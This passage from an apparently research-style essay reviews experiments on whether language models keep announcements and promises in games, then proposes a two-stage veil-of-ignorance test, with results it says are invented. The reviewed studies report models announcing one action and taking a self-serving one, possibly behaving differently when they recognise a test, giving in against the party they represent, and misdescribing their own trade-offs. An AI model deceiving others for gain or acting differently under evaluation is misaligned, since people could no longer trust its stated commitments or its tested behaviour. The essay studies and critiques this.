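| All cheap | 3.00 | – |
| One expensive, four cheap | 1.80 | 6.80 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −1.80 | 3.20 |
| All expensive | – | 2.00 |

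A player earns more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. GPT-5.2 usually said that it would order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, so every player earned 2.00. Llama announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning an average of 2.99. Llama made everybody better off by breaking its announcements, as a giver does by agreeing to rule K and then paying out under rule E.

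Players can also become more honest without becoming more generous. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second. Its average payoff stayed at about 2.00, so it was still ordering the expensive dish but now usually said so. GPT-5.2 changed similarly in the public goods game, breaking 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last. By then its players earned about 5 tokens each, the amount they would get if nobody contributed.

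Claude's behaviour in the public goods game was more encouraging. It broke all its announcements in the first round but 8% in the last, and its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07. A payoff of 6.07 implies that players contributed about two of their five tokens. They may have learned to trust one another, but playing repeated rounds also gave them a selfish reason to cooperate, because other players could respond to a broken promise in the next round.

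### Binding promises or cheap talk?

Shi and colleagues also mixed models in one group. When a single Llama player announced first in a Diner's Dilemma with four Claude players, it earned an average of 0.02 per round, while each Claude player earned 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 players, Llama earned 0.82 and the others 2.37. The researchers suggest that Llama treats other players' announcements as binding and acts on them, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat them as non-binding.

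If so, one model could exploit another simply because they interpret promises differently. But a simpler explanation for Llama's low earnings is that it may just tend to order the cheap dish. The payoffs imply that it did so in about half the rounds with Claude, and it had also done so in all-Llama groups, even though everyone there announced the expensive dish.

The study provides only weak evidence that models have different ideas of what a promise means. In the groups with Claude, Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's matched Llama's 80% of the time. If only Llama treated announcements as binding, we would expect Llama's rate to be higher. With two Llama players and three GPT-5.2 players, the reported difference in earnings also reverses, with Llama earning more. Even if Llama believed other players' promises, that wouldn't mean it kept its own,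 which it rarely did in this game.

### Abandoning an agreement or revising it

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) distinguished reneging from open renegotiation in a game for pairs of models. Each model had private projects that required resources from a shared supply. Each could send the other up to five messages before they submitted their purchases. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, neither earned anything in that round.

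The researchers recorded "agreement abandonment" when a model publicly committed to a specific action, such as taking four units of wood, and then did something materially different without first publicly revising the commitment. The commitment counted even if the other model had not accepted it, as long as that model could reasonably rely on it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games. The models abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds in which they asked for too much. Both rates include rounds in which nobody made a specific commitment, so they don't measure the share of commitments the models broke. The researchers give no separate rate for openly revised agreements. Their closest category, in which models notice a misunderstanding and repair it, covers 23.8% of rounds, but it also includes exchanges with no prior agreement.

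Another language model did this coding. On a sample of 40 rounds, it agreed reasonably well with human coders about abandoned agreements, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). For repaired misunderstandings, kappa was only 0.30.

Models sometimes abandon an agreement without deliberately breaking it. In one game, a model proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood, and the partner accepted. The first model then recalculated its best purchase and asked for 10 wood, which would let it run a project twice and earn 18 instead of 9. Together they had asked for 12 wood when only 10 was available, so both got nothing.

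Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" because the model's private reasoning did not mention the split it had proposed. But the new purchase also offered twice the reward. We would need to know whether models forget as often when the agreement favours them. If they forget less often in that case, the forgetting is partly self-serving, much as Batson's participants tended to ignore a coin flip that went against them.

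Confusion about what the partner needed explains little of why the models abandoned agreements. When the researchers showed one pairing of models both sides' projects, the share of rounds with conflicting beliefs about the game fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but the rate of agreement abandonment fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

### Promises made to win a role

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied promises in a public goods game. Five players each received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.32 to every player, so a player who broke a promise to contribute gained 0.68 for each token withheld. In some versions, the players elected a manager every five rounds, who could reward or punish the others.

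The researchers counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%. Across all the experiments, Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its promises, which they describe as about ten times the rate of any other model. A model that rarely contributes can still keep most of its promises. Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of cases when it had no manager and could not communicate, but it broke just 0.9% of its promises.

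Accountability affected some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises when everybody could see whom the manager had punished and why. When punishment was anonymous, they broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. Qwen broke about 21% either way. The three increases are small, and Seyedin and colleagues ran only a few trials of each version and report no measure of variation, so chance could explain them.

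The elections come closest to a promise made before the player's role is settled. Candidates could privately offer voters a reward for their vote. The winner became the manager, and each token spent on rewards came out of the manager's own earnings. Of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward, players fulfilled 18%, voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%, which leaves 10% unexplained. If these categories don't overlap, managers kept their side in about a third of the deals that voters had honoured (18% out of 51%).

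These candidates did not know whether they would win, but they were not choosing behind a veil of ignorance, because they made their offers to get the manager's role and each offer favoured one voter over the others. A candidate who breaks such a deal breaks a bargain, but not necessarily a principle of fairness. The researchers also don't say how many deals they traced.

### From announcements to rules chosen behind a veil

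Models broke promises in these studies, which gives us reason to doubt that a model will follow a rule merely because it chose the rule earlier. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama and GPT-5.2 broke their announcements at almost the same rate but for opposite reasons, so a simple count of broken rules can mislead.

The rate at which people kept their agreements isn't comparable to the rate at which models followed their announcements. In the main experiments that used a veil, people kept about 40% to 70% of their non-binding agreements, which were rules they had agreed to with others. Models did what their announcement said in 43.4% of scenarios, but they had been given that announcement to treat as their own.

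Announcements can also be used strategically, unlike a rule chosen alone behind a veil. A diner who promises to order the cheap dish may persuade the others to do the same and then profit by breaking the promise. In the example with E and K, the receiver makes no move, so the giver can't profit by misleading them. A selfish model might still pretend to favour E if the group had to agree before anyone could play, as some people may have done in the exclusion game.

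When a model announces an action in the Diner's Dilemma, it already knows which dish will give it a higher payoff, so it can plan to break its word. Behind a veil, it could plan to break E if it became the giver, but it wouldn't yet know whether it would have the chance. It might therefore choose E sincerely and be tempted to break it only after learning its role. Apart from the elections, none of these studies has players learn their roles after making a commitment.

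Expectations about other players could raise or lower the rate of promise-breaking. In the public goods game, a model may hold back its tokens because it expects the others to do so, a reason that a giver doesn't have. But a giver who plays once doesn't have to worry about retaliation from the receiver, as a player in a ten-round game does.

The effect of the instruction to maximise the payout is the hardest to separate from the results. A model given this instruction obeys the user by applying K, and can keep E only by disobeying and giving up 40 points. Applying K would be better evidence of a weak commitment if the model had chosen E under neutral instructions and nobody had told it to earn as much as possible.

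## How can the question be tested directly on a language model?

This test is a proposal, and all its results are invented. It uses the earlier example, in which the giver and the receiver get 50 points each under rule E, while under rule K the giver gets 90 and the receiver gets 30. The same model chooses a rule before it has a role, then makes a second decision once it has one.

### The two stages

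In the first stage, the model reads what each role would get under each rule and that it has an equal chance of drawing any of the three roles. It then chooses E or K. In half of the runs, the instructions say that this choice is final. In the other half, they say that everyone can choose again after the draw. The model then states in its own words whether its choice binds it. The main results come from runs in which the choice was final and the model said so, because a switch can break a commitment only in those runs.

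The provisional runs test whether a model keeps E because it agreed to E. If so, it should keep E more often when the agreement was final. If it keeps E just as often after a provisional choice, it may just tend to repeat its earlier answers.

A random number generator then assigns the role, which stays the same for the rest of the run. The message that reveals it should differ between roles only in the role's name and payoffs. Each run then goes into one of four arms:

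| Arm | What the model does next | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Says which rule should apply | All three roles |
| Action | Divides the money | The giver or, in a second version, the bystander |
| Renegotiation | Proposes new terms or answers a request for them | All three roles |
| No reveal | Chooses again while the draw is still to come | No roles yet |

The arms are separate because answering one question can influence the answer to the next. A giver who has just called E the right rule may pay out under E to be consistent.

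Normally only the giver divides the money, so the action arm would have no bystanders for comparison. In the second version, the bystander instead divides the money between the other two and gains nothing either way. Before its first choice, the model must be told who will divide the money.

The no-reveal arm measures how often the model changes its answer when it has learned nothing new. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a similar control with eleven models. They replayed conversations in which a model had already answered a question, with and without pushback from the user, and counted only the additional answer changes that occurred with pushback. This control matters because some models change their answers even without pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for up to 26% of its answers to harder arithmetic questions.

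Huang and Zhang's results also give a reason to ask the model to name a rule rather than say whether it still supports E. Under pressure, models' answers to yes/no questions often drifted towards "no", even when the researchers balanced the two ways of phrasing the question.

### Calculating the switch rate

The two main measures are:

switch rate = (runs in which the second choice differs from the first) / (all runs in the group)

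self-serving difference = (switch rate of the role that gains by switching) − (switch rate of bystanders)

Suppose two models each have 100 runs per role in the endorsement arm, and every run began with a final choice of E. The table shows how many runs switched to K.

| Role | Gain from switching | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver | +40 | 45 | 30 |
| Receiver | −20 | 6 | 31 |
| Bystander | 0 | 8 | 29 |
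| Self-serving difference | | 0.37 | 0.01 |

For model A, the difference is 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37. Its standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 100), or about 0.057. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.48. Because the interval excludes zero, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between givers and bystanders.

Model B switches often, but its role has almost no effect on how often. The interval for its self-serving difference runs from about −0.12 to 0.14. We would see this pattern if the model chose E 70% of the time and ignored its earlier answer, because about 30% of the runs that began with E would then end with K. Huang and Zhang call this baseline a memoryless redraw. On moral questions without pushback, the models they tested changed their answers much less often than this baseline, so a model's earlier answer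 usually has some influence on its later one.

The no-reveal arm helps to explain model B's behaviour. If the model also switches in about 30 of 100 runs there, it is just unstable. If it switches in only 7, something about the reveal, perhaps the additional text, makes it switch more often in every role.

Runs that begin with K need their own calculation, because there the receiver is the role that gains by switching.

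The interval for model A also assumes that the runs are independent. If the researchers repeat ten wordings of the instructions ten times each, as Einwiller and colleagues did with the dictator game, runs that share a wording will probably resemble each other. If the correlation within each wording is 0.1 and the wordings affect givers and bystanders separately, the margin grows from 0.11 to about 0.15. Using a single wording 100 times would avoid this problem, but we would learn only about that wording.

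### What the model remembers

People in an experiment remember how they voted a few minutes ago. A model knows about its earlier choice only if the text in front of it includes that choice. *NormCoRe* recommends making such hidden assumptions of human experiments explicit when adapting them for AI agents. The test therefore has three memory conditions:

- In the same conversation, the model can see its first choice and any reasons it wrote.
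- In a fresh conversation, it learns its role without seeing any record of the first choice.
- In a fresh conversation with a quotation, the user's message tells it which rule it chose.

A giver in a fresh conversation without the quotation has no record of an agreement to break, so its choice shows how the model divides the money when it has made no commitment. In a human experiment, people who chose E might differ from people who had never made a choice. Here the same model answers every time and retains nothing from earlier conversations, so the comparison is fair as long as the instructions are identical.

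Suppose that 80 of 100 givers in the fresh conversation pay out under K, compared with 45 of 100 in the same conversation. Seeing the earlier choice would then have lowered the rate by 35 percentage points. If the rate in the fresh conversation is close to zero, as it may be for a generous model, it can't fall much further.

### Commitment or anchoring?

A 35-point reduction wouldn't prove that the model was honouring an agreement, because models also tend to stick to earlier answers when no agreement is involved.

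In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave each model advice that supposedly came from another model and let it answer again. In some runs the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it couldn't. It never changed its answer when the first one was visible and the advice contained no information.

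The model wasn't just copying the answer it saw. In an easier task, the researchers showed it a wrong answer as its own, and it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. But ownership did matter, because the model changed the first answer about as often when the researchers showed it as another model's (33.2%) as when they hid it (31.3%).

These were factual questions, for which an earlier answer might be a reasonable clue to the truth. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, studied opinions. They had GPT-4o write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, then asked it to disregard the essay and rate him. Its ratings moved in the direction of the essay. The gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was about 4.2 standard deviations when the prompt said GPT-4o could choose which essay to write, and about 3.2 when the prompt assigned one.

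Psychologists explain similar shifts in people by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. Lehr and colleagues consider GPT-4o's behaviour a functional analogue of this. A commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, found that the essay's tone influenced GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it, which would make the essay more like any other text in the prompt. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that new data contradicted this evidence. The effect may also depend on how researchers build the agent. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), agents programmed to follow psychological theories of attitude change shifted their attitudes in simulated dissonance experiments, but a minimal agent never did.

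Researchers can add two versions to the two-stage test, drawing on both sides of this dispute. In one, they assign rule E to the model instead of letting it choose. In the other, they quote E as a different participant's choice. If givers pay out under E as often in these versions as in the original, mentioning E is probably enough to influence them. If they pay out more often after choosing E themselves, making the choice matters, and comparing final and provisional choices can then show whether the agreement matters too.

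Small details of the quotation could also change the result. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), Wang and Koch gave each of eight models moral dilemmas and a position it had not favoured. GPT-4o came to prefer that position to its original one 91% of the time when the prompt labelled it as GPT-4o's own previous answer, 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user, and 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. In a smaller test, removing the word "your" from "your previous answer" reduced the rate from about 81% to 13%.

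Five of the eight models adopted a supposed earlier answer only 12% to 42% of the time. Wang and Koch describe these five as newer, but one of them is Phi-4, which Wang and Koch group with the older models elsewhere, so age may not explain the difference.

The proposed test could measure how strong this effect is by including false quotations. For example, a receiver that chose E could be shown a record saying it chose K. If it then picks K, it gives up 20 points to keep an agreement it never made. If many receivers did this, the quoted condition would be measuring deference to the record more than commitment.

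The same choice may also influence the model more in the original conversation than in a quotation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers attributed to the user. In the original conversation, the choice of E appears as the model's own reply, while the quotation is part of the user's message. A difference between the two conditions could therefore come from the format alone.

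Researchers can test this more directly on open models, whose internal workings they can inspect. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 such models pairs of questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He fixed the first answer as "yes" or "no", and this one word shifted the model's answer to the second question. Each model represented the earlier answer largely along a single direction in its internal activity. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random one left most of it.

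Researchers could remove the same direction before the giver divides the money. If the giver then behaves as it does in a fresh conversation, it probably kept to E because of the same general influence of earlier answers. But Armstrong studied yes/no questions, and a choice between two rules may work differently. Removing the direction also changed how two of the models answered questions asked on their own. And an earlier answer doesn't always make the next one more like it. In the instruction-trained versions of three models, strengthening the signal pushed the second answer the opposite way for 14% to 49% of questions.

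### Proposing new terms and giving in to requests

The renegotiation arm has two versions, because a model can ask for a new rule itself or agree to somebody else's request.

In the first version, the model may send the others a message before anyone divides the money. Researchers record whether it openly asks for a different rule and whether it offers compensation. The model then receives a scripted reply accepting or refusing its proposal. A giver that proposes K and is refused has reneged only if it still pays out under K.

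In the second version, a scripted participant asks the model to change the rule. If the model chose E, for example, the giver asks it, as receiver, to accept K. Suppose 40 of 100 receivers agree, but only 6 of 100 switch to K when the researchers delete the request from an otherwise identical conversation. The request accounts for 34 of the 40 switches. Without this control, researchers might conclude that the model switched because K's larger total was worth the loss of 20 points.

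Models may well give in like this. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of cases after receiving opposing advice, even though it could see its original answer. It gave this advice about twice as much weight as an ideal reasoner would.

The wording of the request needs to vary too. Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who questioned the answer. The rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its moral verdict rose by 38 percentage points after a fairly confident opinion and by 5 points after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A test that used only "I think K would be better" could therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from a test that used only "Are you sure that E is fair?"

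Models were easier to sway on questions where their own answers had been fairly evenly split, with effects almost 40 points larger than on questions they always answered the same way. A model that chooses E in 55 of 100 first-stage runs will therefore probably be easier to persuade than one that chooses it in 99, even if their roles influence both equally. Researchers should report this first-stage split alongside the switch rate.

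Reversing the request can help distinguish persuasion from deference. If the model began with K and is now the giver, the receiver can ask it to accept E. A model that agrees to both changes may be responding to the request itself. If it refuses to move to K but accepts E, it more plausibly prefers equality, particularly since it loses 40 points by accepting E.

The number of participants who disagree with a model also affects whether it keeps its answer. Wang and Koch put a model in a group with three others that argued for assigned positions. Five stronger models stayed confident in their first answers when one of the three supported them. When all three disagreed, these models gave up their first answers in 41.5% of cases, and two weaker models did so in 91.5%. In a test with three roles, one or both of the other participants can make the request, and a bystander who joins in has nothing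 to gain.

### The goal in the prompt

The studies of announcements told models to maximise their payout. This test measures the effect of such an instruction by giving the model no goal in half of the runs and telling it in the other half to earn as many points as it can.

If the instruction comes before the first choice, a model that follows it should choose K, which has the higher average, so few runs will start with E. If it comes after the draw, a giver can follow it only by abandoning E. The main result should therefore come from the runs without a goal.

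Points in those runs are worth nothing to a model unless the prompt gives it a reason to pursue them, so a giver might keep E because it loses little by doing so. The researchers could have the model act for a user who receives the points, but the giver might then take 90 because its task is to serve the user. A better check is to vary how many points the giver would gain by abandoning E.

### Separating preferences from errors

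A giver may also pay out under K by mistake. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate what a model values together with several kinds of imperfect choice. For a single decision after a choice of E, a simplified version of their formula is:

P(K) = (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(b − βd)) + ε/2

Here d is how much more the model values K than E, and β is how closely its choices follow those values. The term b is its tendency to repeat its previous choice, whatever the payoffs. The lapse rate, ε, is the share of decisions it makes at random.

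Suppose model A cares only about its own points, so d is 40 for the giver, 0 for the bystander and −20 for the receiver. With ε = 0.04, b = 2.75 and β = 0.0635, the formula predicts switch rates of about 45%, 8% and 4%, close to the invented results. About 2 percentage points of the bystanders' 8% come from lapses and 6 from ordinary variation.

One set of results can't confirm this explanation, because other values could fit just as well. But the formula also predicts how the switch rate changes as K becomes more or less attractive to the giver. The rate should be about 20% for a temptation of 20 points and 90% for a temptation of 80. If it stays at 45% throughout, the model isn't responding to the size of the gain, and the word "giver" alone may be affecting its answer. Raising the temptation also raises K's average behind the veil, so fewer runs will start with E.

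Another possible problem for the test is that a model may weigh its partner's payoff differently in different tasks. Abels and colleagues gave three open models 15 standard tasks for measuring preferences, then had them play three games about shared resources and public goods. The models gave roughly equal weight to their own and their partner's payoffs in the standard tasks, but almost no weight to their partner's in the games. The difference remained in the final round, when the models no longer had to plan ahead.

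The two stages should look as similar as possible, with the same payoff table and answer format, so that the effect of such a change of task isn't mistaken for a change of mind. Comparing givers with bystanders who divide the money also helps, since both face the same change of task. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a unique separation between preferences and errors, so the formula should only supplement these comparisons.

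### Recognising the game or the test

A model's training data may include texts about the veil of ignorance, the dictator game and people who break agreements. If the model recognises the experiment, it may reproduce a result from those texts without responding to the payoffs.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) deals with this by using several versions of each game. The first is the original, the second has a new story and new labels, and the third also has different numbers. The fourth changes the payoffs so that the behaviour researchers usually observe in people is no longer profitable. In the ultimatum game, for example, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing.

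For the two-stage test, the new story could involve three teams dividing computer time, with no mention of a veil. In the version with changed payoffs, K could pay the giver 30 and the receiver 90. A giver that responds to its own gain should now keep E, while one imitating a story about selfish givers may still switch.

Using several stories also lets researchers check whether the result generalises. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for one-shot games in which only the description changes. Researchers fit a model of behaviour to some descriptions and test its predictions on another. If the switch rates from four stories fail to predict those in a fifth, the self-serving difference may depend more on the particular stories than on the language model.

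New stories won't prevent a model from noticing that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this could distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A giver might keep E for the first reason or take 90 points for the second.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little change in reasoning models' behaviour when the models said they were being tested. However, it also describes a study which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Asking the model afterwards whether it suspected a test is therefore useful but can't settle the matter. Researchers could also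 place the same decision inside a longer, ordinary-looking task and see whether the self-serving difference changes.

### Choosing the main comparison in advance

The endorsement arm has three groups, the action arm has two, each of the two versions of renegotiation has three, and the no-reveal arm has one. Testing these 12 groups under three memory conditions and two goals makes 72 groups, or 7,200 runs at 100 runs per group. Provisional choices, false quotations and new stories add more runs, but the total is still small compared with the roughly 760,000 replays that Huang and Zhang ran. A model that rarely chooses E will need many more first-stage runs to fill the groups.

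With so many combinations, researchers could easily find one that supports the conclusion they prefer. *NormCoRe* calls the selective tuning of such choices "translation hacking". Researchers should therefore name one main comparison before collecting data. A sensible candidate is to compare how givers and bystanders divide the money in the action arm, after a final choice of E in the same conversation and with no goal in the prompt.

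## What would keeping or dropping the rule reveal about a model's stated principles?

A model that calls rule E fair behind the veil has stated a principle. That statement is useful only if it helps us predict what the model will do, particularly when another choice would benefit it more. The two-stage test has several possible results, most of which have more than one explanation.

### Switching that follows the gain

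If givers who chose E often pay out under K, while bystanders who divide the money rarely do, this would suggest that the model's stated principle doesn't govern its actions when following it is costly.

The principle may still influence the model's choices. If givers keep E when K would earn them 10 extra points but drop it for 40, we would learn more from finding the gain at which they switch than from calling the model sincere or insincere.

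The endorsement arm separates two kinds of failure. As giver, a model might say that K is the fairer rule, or it might still call E fair while taking the 90, like Hume's knave. In the second case, asking the model about fairness wouldn't reveal the problem.

Asking a model to explain itself may not help either. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, give an example in which GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should depend on contribution. They then asked it for the likely reason that someone who contributed 5% less than others insisted on equal bonuses. When this person was a colleague, GPT-4.1 answered that he wanted to maximise his pay. When the person was "you", it answered that performance is hard to measure.

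Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from the principle. But they asked about motives, not about how to divide the bonuses, so GPT-4.1 could still have favoured pay by contribution. The example is better evidence that a model may describe the same behaviour more kindly when it is the model's own.

### Switching in every role

If models drop their first choice about equally often as givers, receivers and bystanders, self-interest is a poor explanation. The first answer may have been unstable, in which case the model had no settled principle. Or the model may have judged chances before the draw and outcomes after it, as many people did with the lottery tickets. In that case it does have a principle, but its first answer stated only the part about chances.

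A model that judges outcomes after the draw should mostly switch from K to E, because E makes the payoffs more equal. An unstable model that usually picks E would also leave K more often than it leaves E, but it would do so in the no-reveal arm too. A model that judges outcomes has no reason to switch before the draw.

### Receivers who accept less

A receiver that chose E and then accepts K gives up 20 points. If it does this only when the giver asks, it is probably deferring to the giver.

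In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) call it capitulation when an agent acting for somebody else gives in to the other side. In their example, an agent is selling a used car for an owner who wants $15,000 and will accept no less than $12,000. The buyer makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts. Li and Shi attribute such failures to the training that makes models agreeable, which leads them to defer to whoever is speaking. This is plausible, but their main argument for it is that capitulation resembles sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

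A receiver's principle doesn't protect the weaker party if the receiver defers to the giver, even though deferring isn't selfish. The receiver would keep E only until the giver asked for something else.

The receiver might instead accept K because K has the larger total. To check, researchers could reduce the giver's payoff under K from 90 to 60 after the first choice and leave the receiver's at 30. The total would then be 130 under K and 140 under E, so if the receiver still accepted K, a larger total could not be the reason.

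### Following instructions

A model might keep E under neutral instructions and drop it only when instructed to earn as many points as possible. The simplest explanation is that the model follows instructions. Its stated principle is then a default that a user can override.

There is good evidence that instructions can affect models more than incentives do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted about 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In the main experiment, the researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries but were not shown these promises.

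| Version tested | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| Winning would fund an outcome the model ranked high | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urged the model to make a strong effort | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Prompt called the model "world-class" | Prompt called it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning would fund something harmful | No funded outcome | 40.5% |

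The models didn't write noticeably better for outcomes they had ranked high. Their writing for those outcomes won about half the time, as it would if the outcome made no difference. Urging the models to try harder did improve their work.

Instructions about values also influence choices in games. Abels and colleagues told models how much to care about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. The priorities they inferred from the models' choices correlated with the instructions at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. But models told to care only about the environment gave it almost all the weight in one game and less than half in another.

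### A rule kept in every role

If the model keeps its rule whether or not it would gain points by switching, its stated principle may be firm. The model may instead be repeating its earlier answer, or points may have too little effect on its choices to make it switch.

Zhou and Ackerman's results make it plausible that models are indifferent to points. If a model doesn't work harder for an outcome it ranks high, an extra 40 points in an invented game may not tempt it at all. But a giver has to choose directly between 50 and 90 points rather than work for them, and the same models chose between outcomes very consistently.

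Researchers could settle this by separately offering the giver a choice between 50 and 90 points when nobody else's payoff depends on the answer. A model that nearly always takes the 90, but keeps E when dropping it would hurt the receiver, is giving up points it would otherwise take. If it picks 50 about as often as 90, we learn little from its keeping E.

If a model keeps its rule, it is hard to tell whether it is committed to the rule or only repeating its earlier answer. Gu and colleagues wanted a fresh conversation for each question so that earlier answers wouldn't influence later ones. In the two-stage test, that influence is part of what the researchers want to measure.

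A model that keeps E could also be following either of two principles: that equal shares are fair, or that people should do what they agreed. Giving equal shares in a fresh conversation, with no record of the agreement, is evidence for the first. Better evidence for the second would be a model that chose K as final, drew the role of receiver, which gets the least under K, and still endorsed K. If the same model also gives equal shares as a giver after choosing E, it has kept two different rules against its own interest. A preference for equality or for points wouldn't explain both results, although a tendency to repeat itself still could. Comparing final with provisional choices would help to rule out repetition.

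### When the question creates the gap

Models often make choices that don't match the principles they state. Gu and colleagues asked models 23 general questions, each in 11 wordings, and compared the answers with the models' choices in specific scenarios. On average, the share of answers that favoured the model's stated principle shifted by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For questions about equality and fairness, the shifts were 20 and 25 points, the smallest of the five categories for both models.

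Some of these shifts aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then chose not to swerve a car into two people to save five. The researchers count this as a change of principle, but someone can accept one death to save five without accepting two.

How researchers ask the questions can also create a gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They measured the correlation between the ranking of values from the general comparisons and the ranking from the dilemmas, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

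When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its answers in the general comparisons and its choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the general comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas. Forcing an answer had apparently made weak preferences look firm. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many gave so few definite answers that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

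The two-stage test could use the combination that worked best. Behind the veil, a model could answer that it has no preference between E and K, and researchers would analyse only the runs in which it picked one. The giver would still have to divide the money. Some models may rarely pick a rule, however. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of their general questions.

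Reminding a model of its values may not make its choices match them more closely. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into its prompt before the dilemmas, and this often made its choices match the ranking less closely, including for all the Claude models. They note that earlier work had more success with shorter lists of values, so a reminder of a single rule might work better.

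Models also describe their own trade-offs poorly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have an illness and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers, they estimated how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. For example, someone who thinks a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and who can't defer, should diagnose whenever the chance of illness is above one in five.

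All the models tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, had difficulty describing the trade-off that best explained their decisions and adopting a different one when the prompt specified it. These were medical decisions, but researchers could make a similar comparison with E and K. They could ask the model behind the veil how many points it would give up to keep E, then vary the temptation and see when it drops the rule. If its answer is 60 points but it switches at 20, its statement was wrong, though it may have been an honest mistake.

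Observing a model in a similar game may be more informative than asking it. Abels and colleagues found that priorities inferred from one game were generally a better match for those inferred from another game than answers to standard one-off tasks were, especially for money and the environment.

### Does a model have a position to hide?

A more basic objection is that the veil has nothing to hide from a language model. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that a wealthy person reasoning behind a veil still has a lifetime of experience being wealthy. A model has no class, race or childhood to set aside. Its training text describes many social positions, so it might approach impartiality by combining them, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere".

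If he is right, "you are the giver" is just one more line of text, and a model that switches rules after reading it is responding to a new prompt rather than betraying a position it held.

Neuman doesn't assume that models are impartial. He lists four possible sources of impartial-sounding answers:

- The model really does reason in a way that ignores identity.
- It averages the views in its training text.
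- It repeats the views of the groups that write most of that text.
- Its later training rewarded the language of fairness and inclusion.

He argues that wording alone can't distinguish these, and proposes comparing models given no identity, a known one, or an unknown one. He also suggests inventing groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that familiar labels don't trigger stock answers. Comparing a model before and after its later training could show where its principles came from, but not whether it holds them, since people also learn their principles from others.

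An assigned identity can change a model's judgements. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match the names "GPT" and "Gemini" with good and bad words. When the prompt gave it no identity, about 53% of its answers favoured GPT, which is close to chance. That share rose to 94% when one line in the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini.

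The effect extended to more practical decisions. When GPT-4o identified as ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12, respectively. These differences are small, but the preference reversed, and telling models to be neutral barely reduced such biases.

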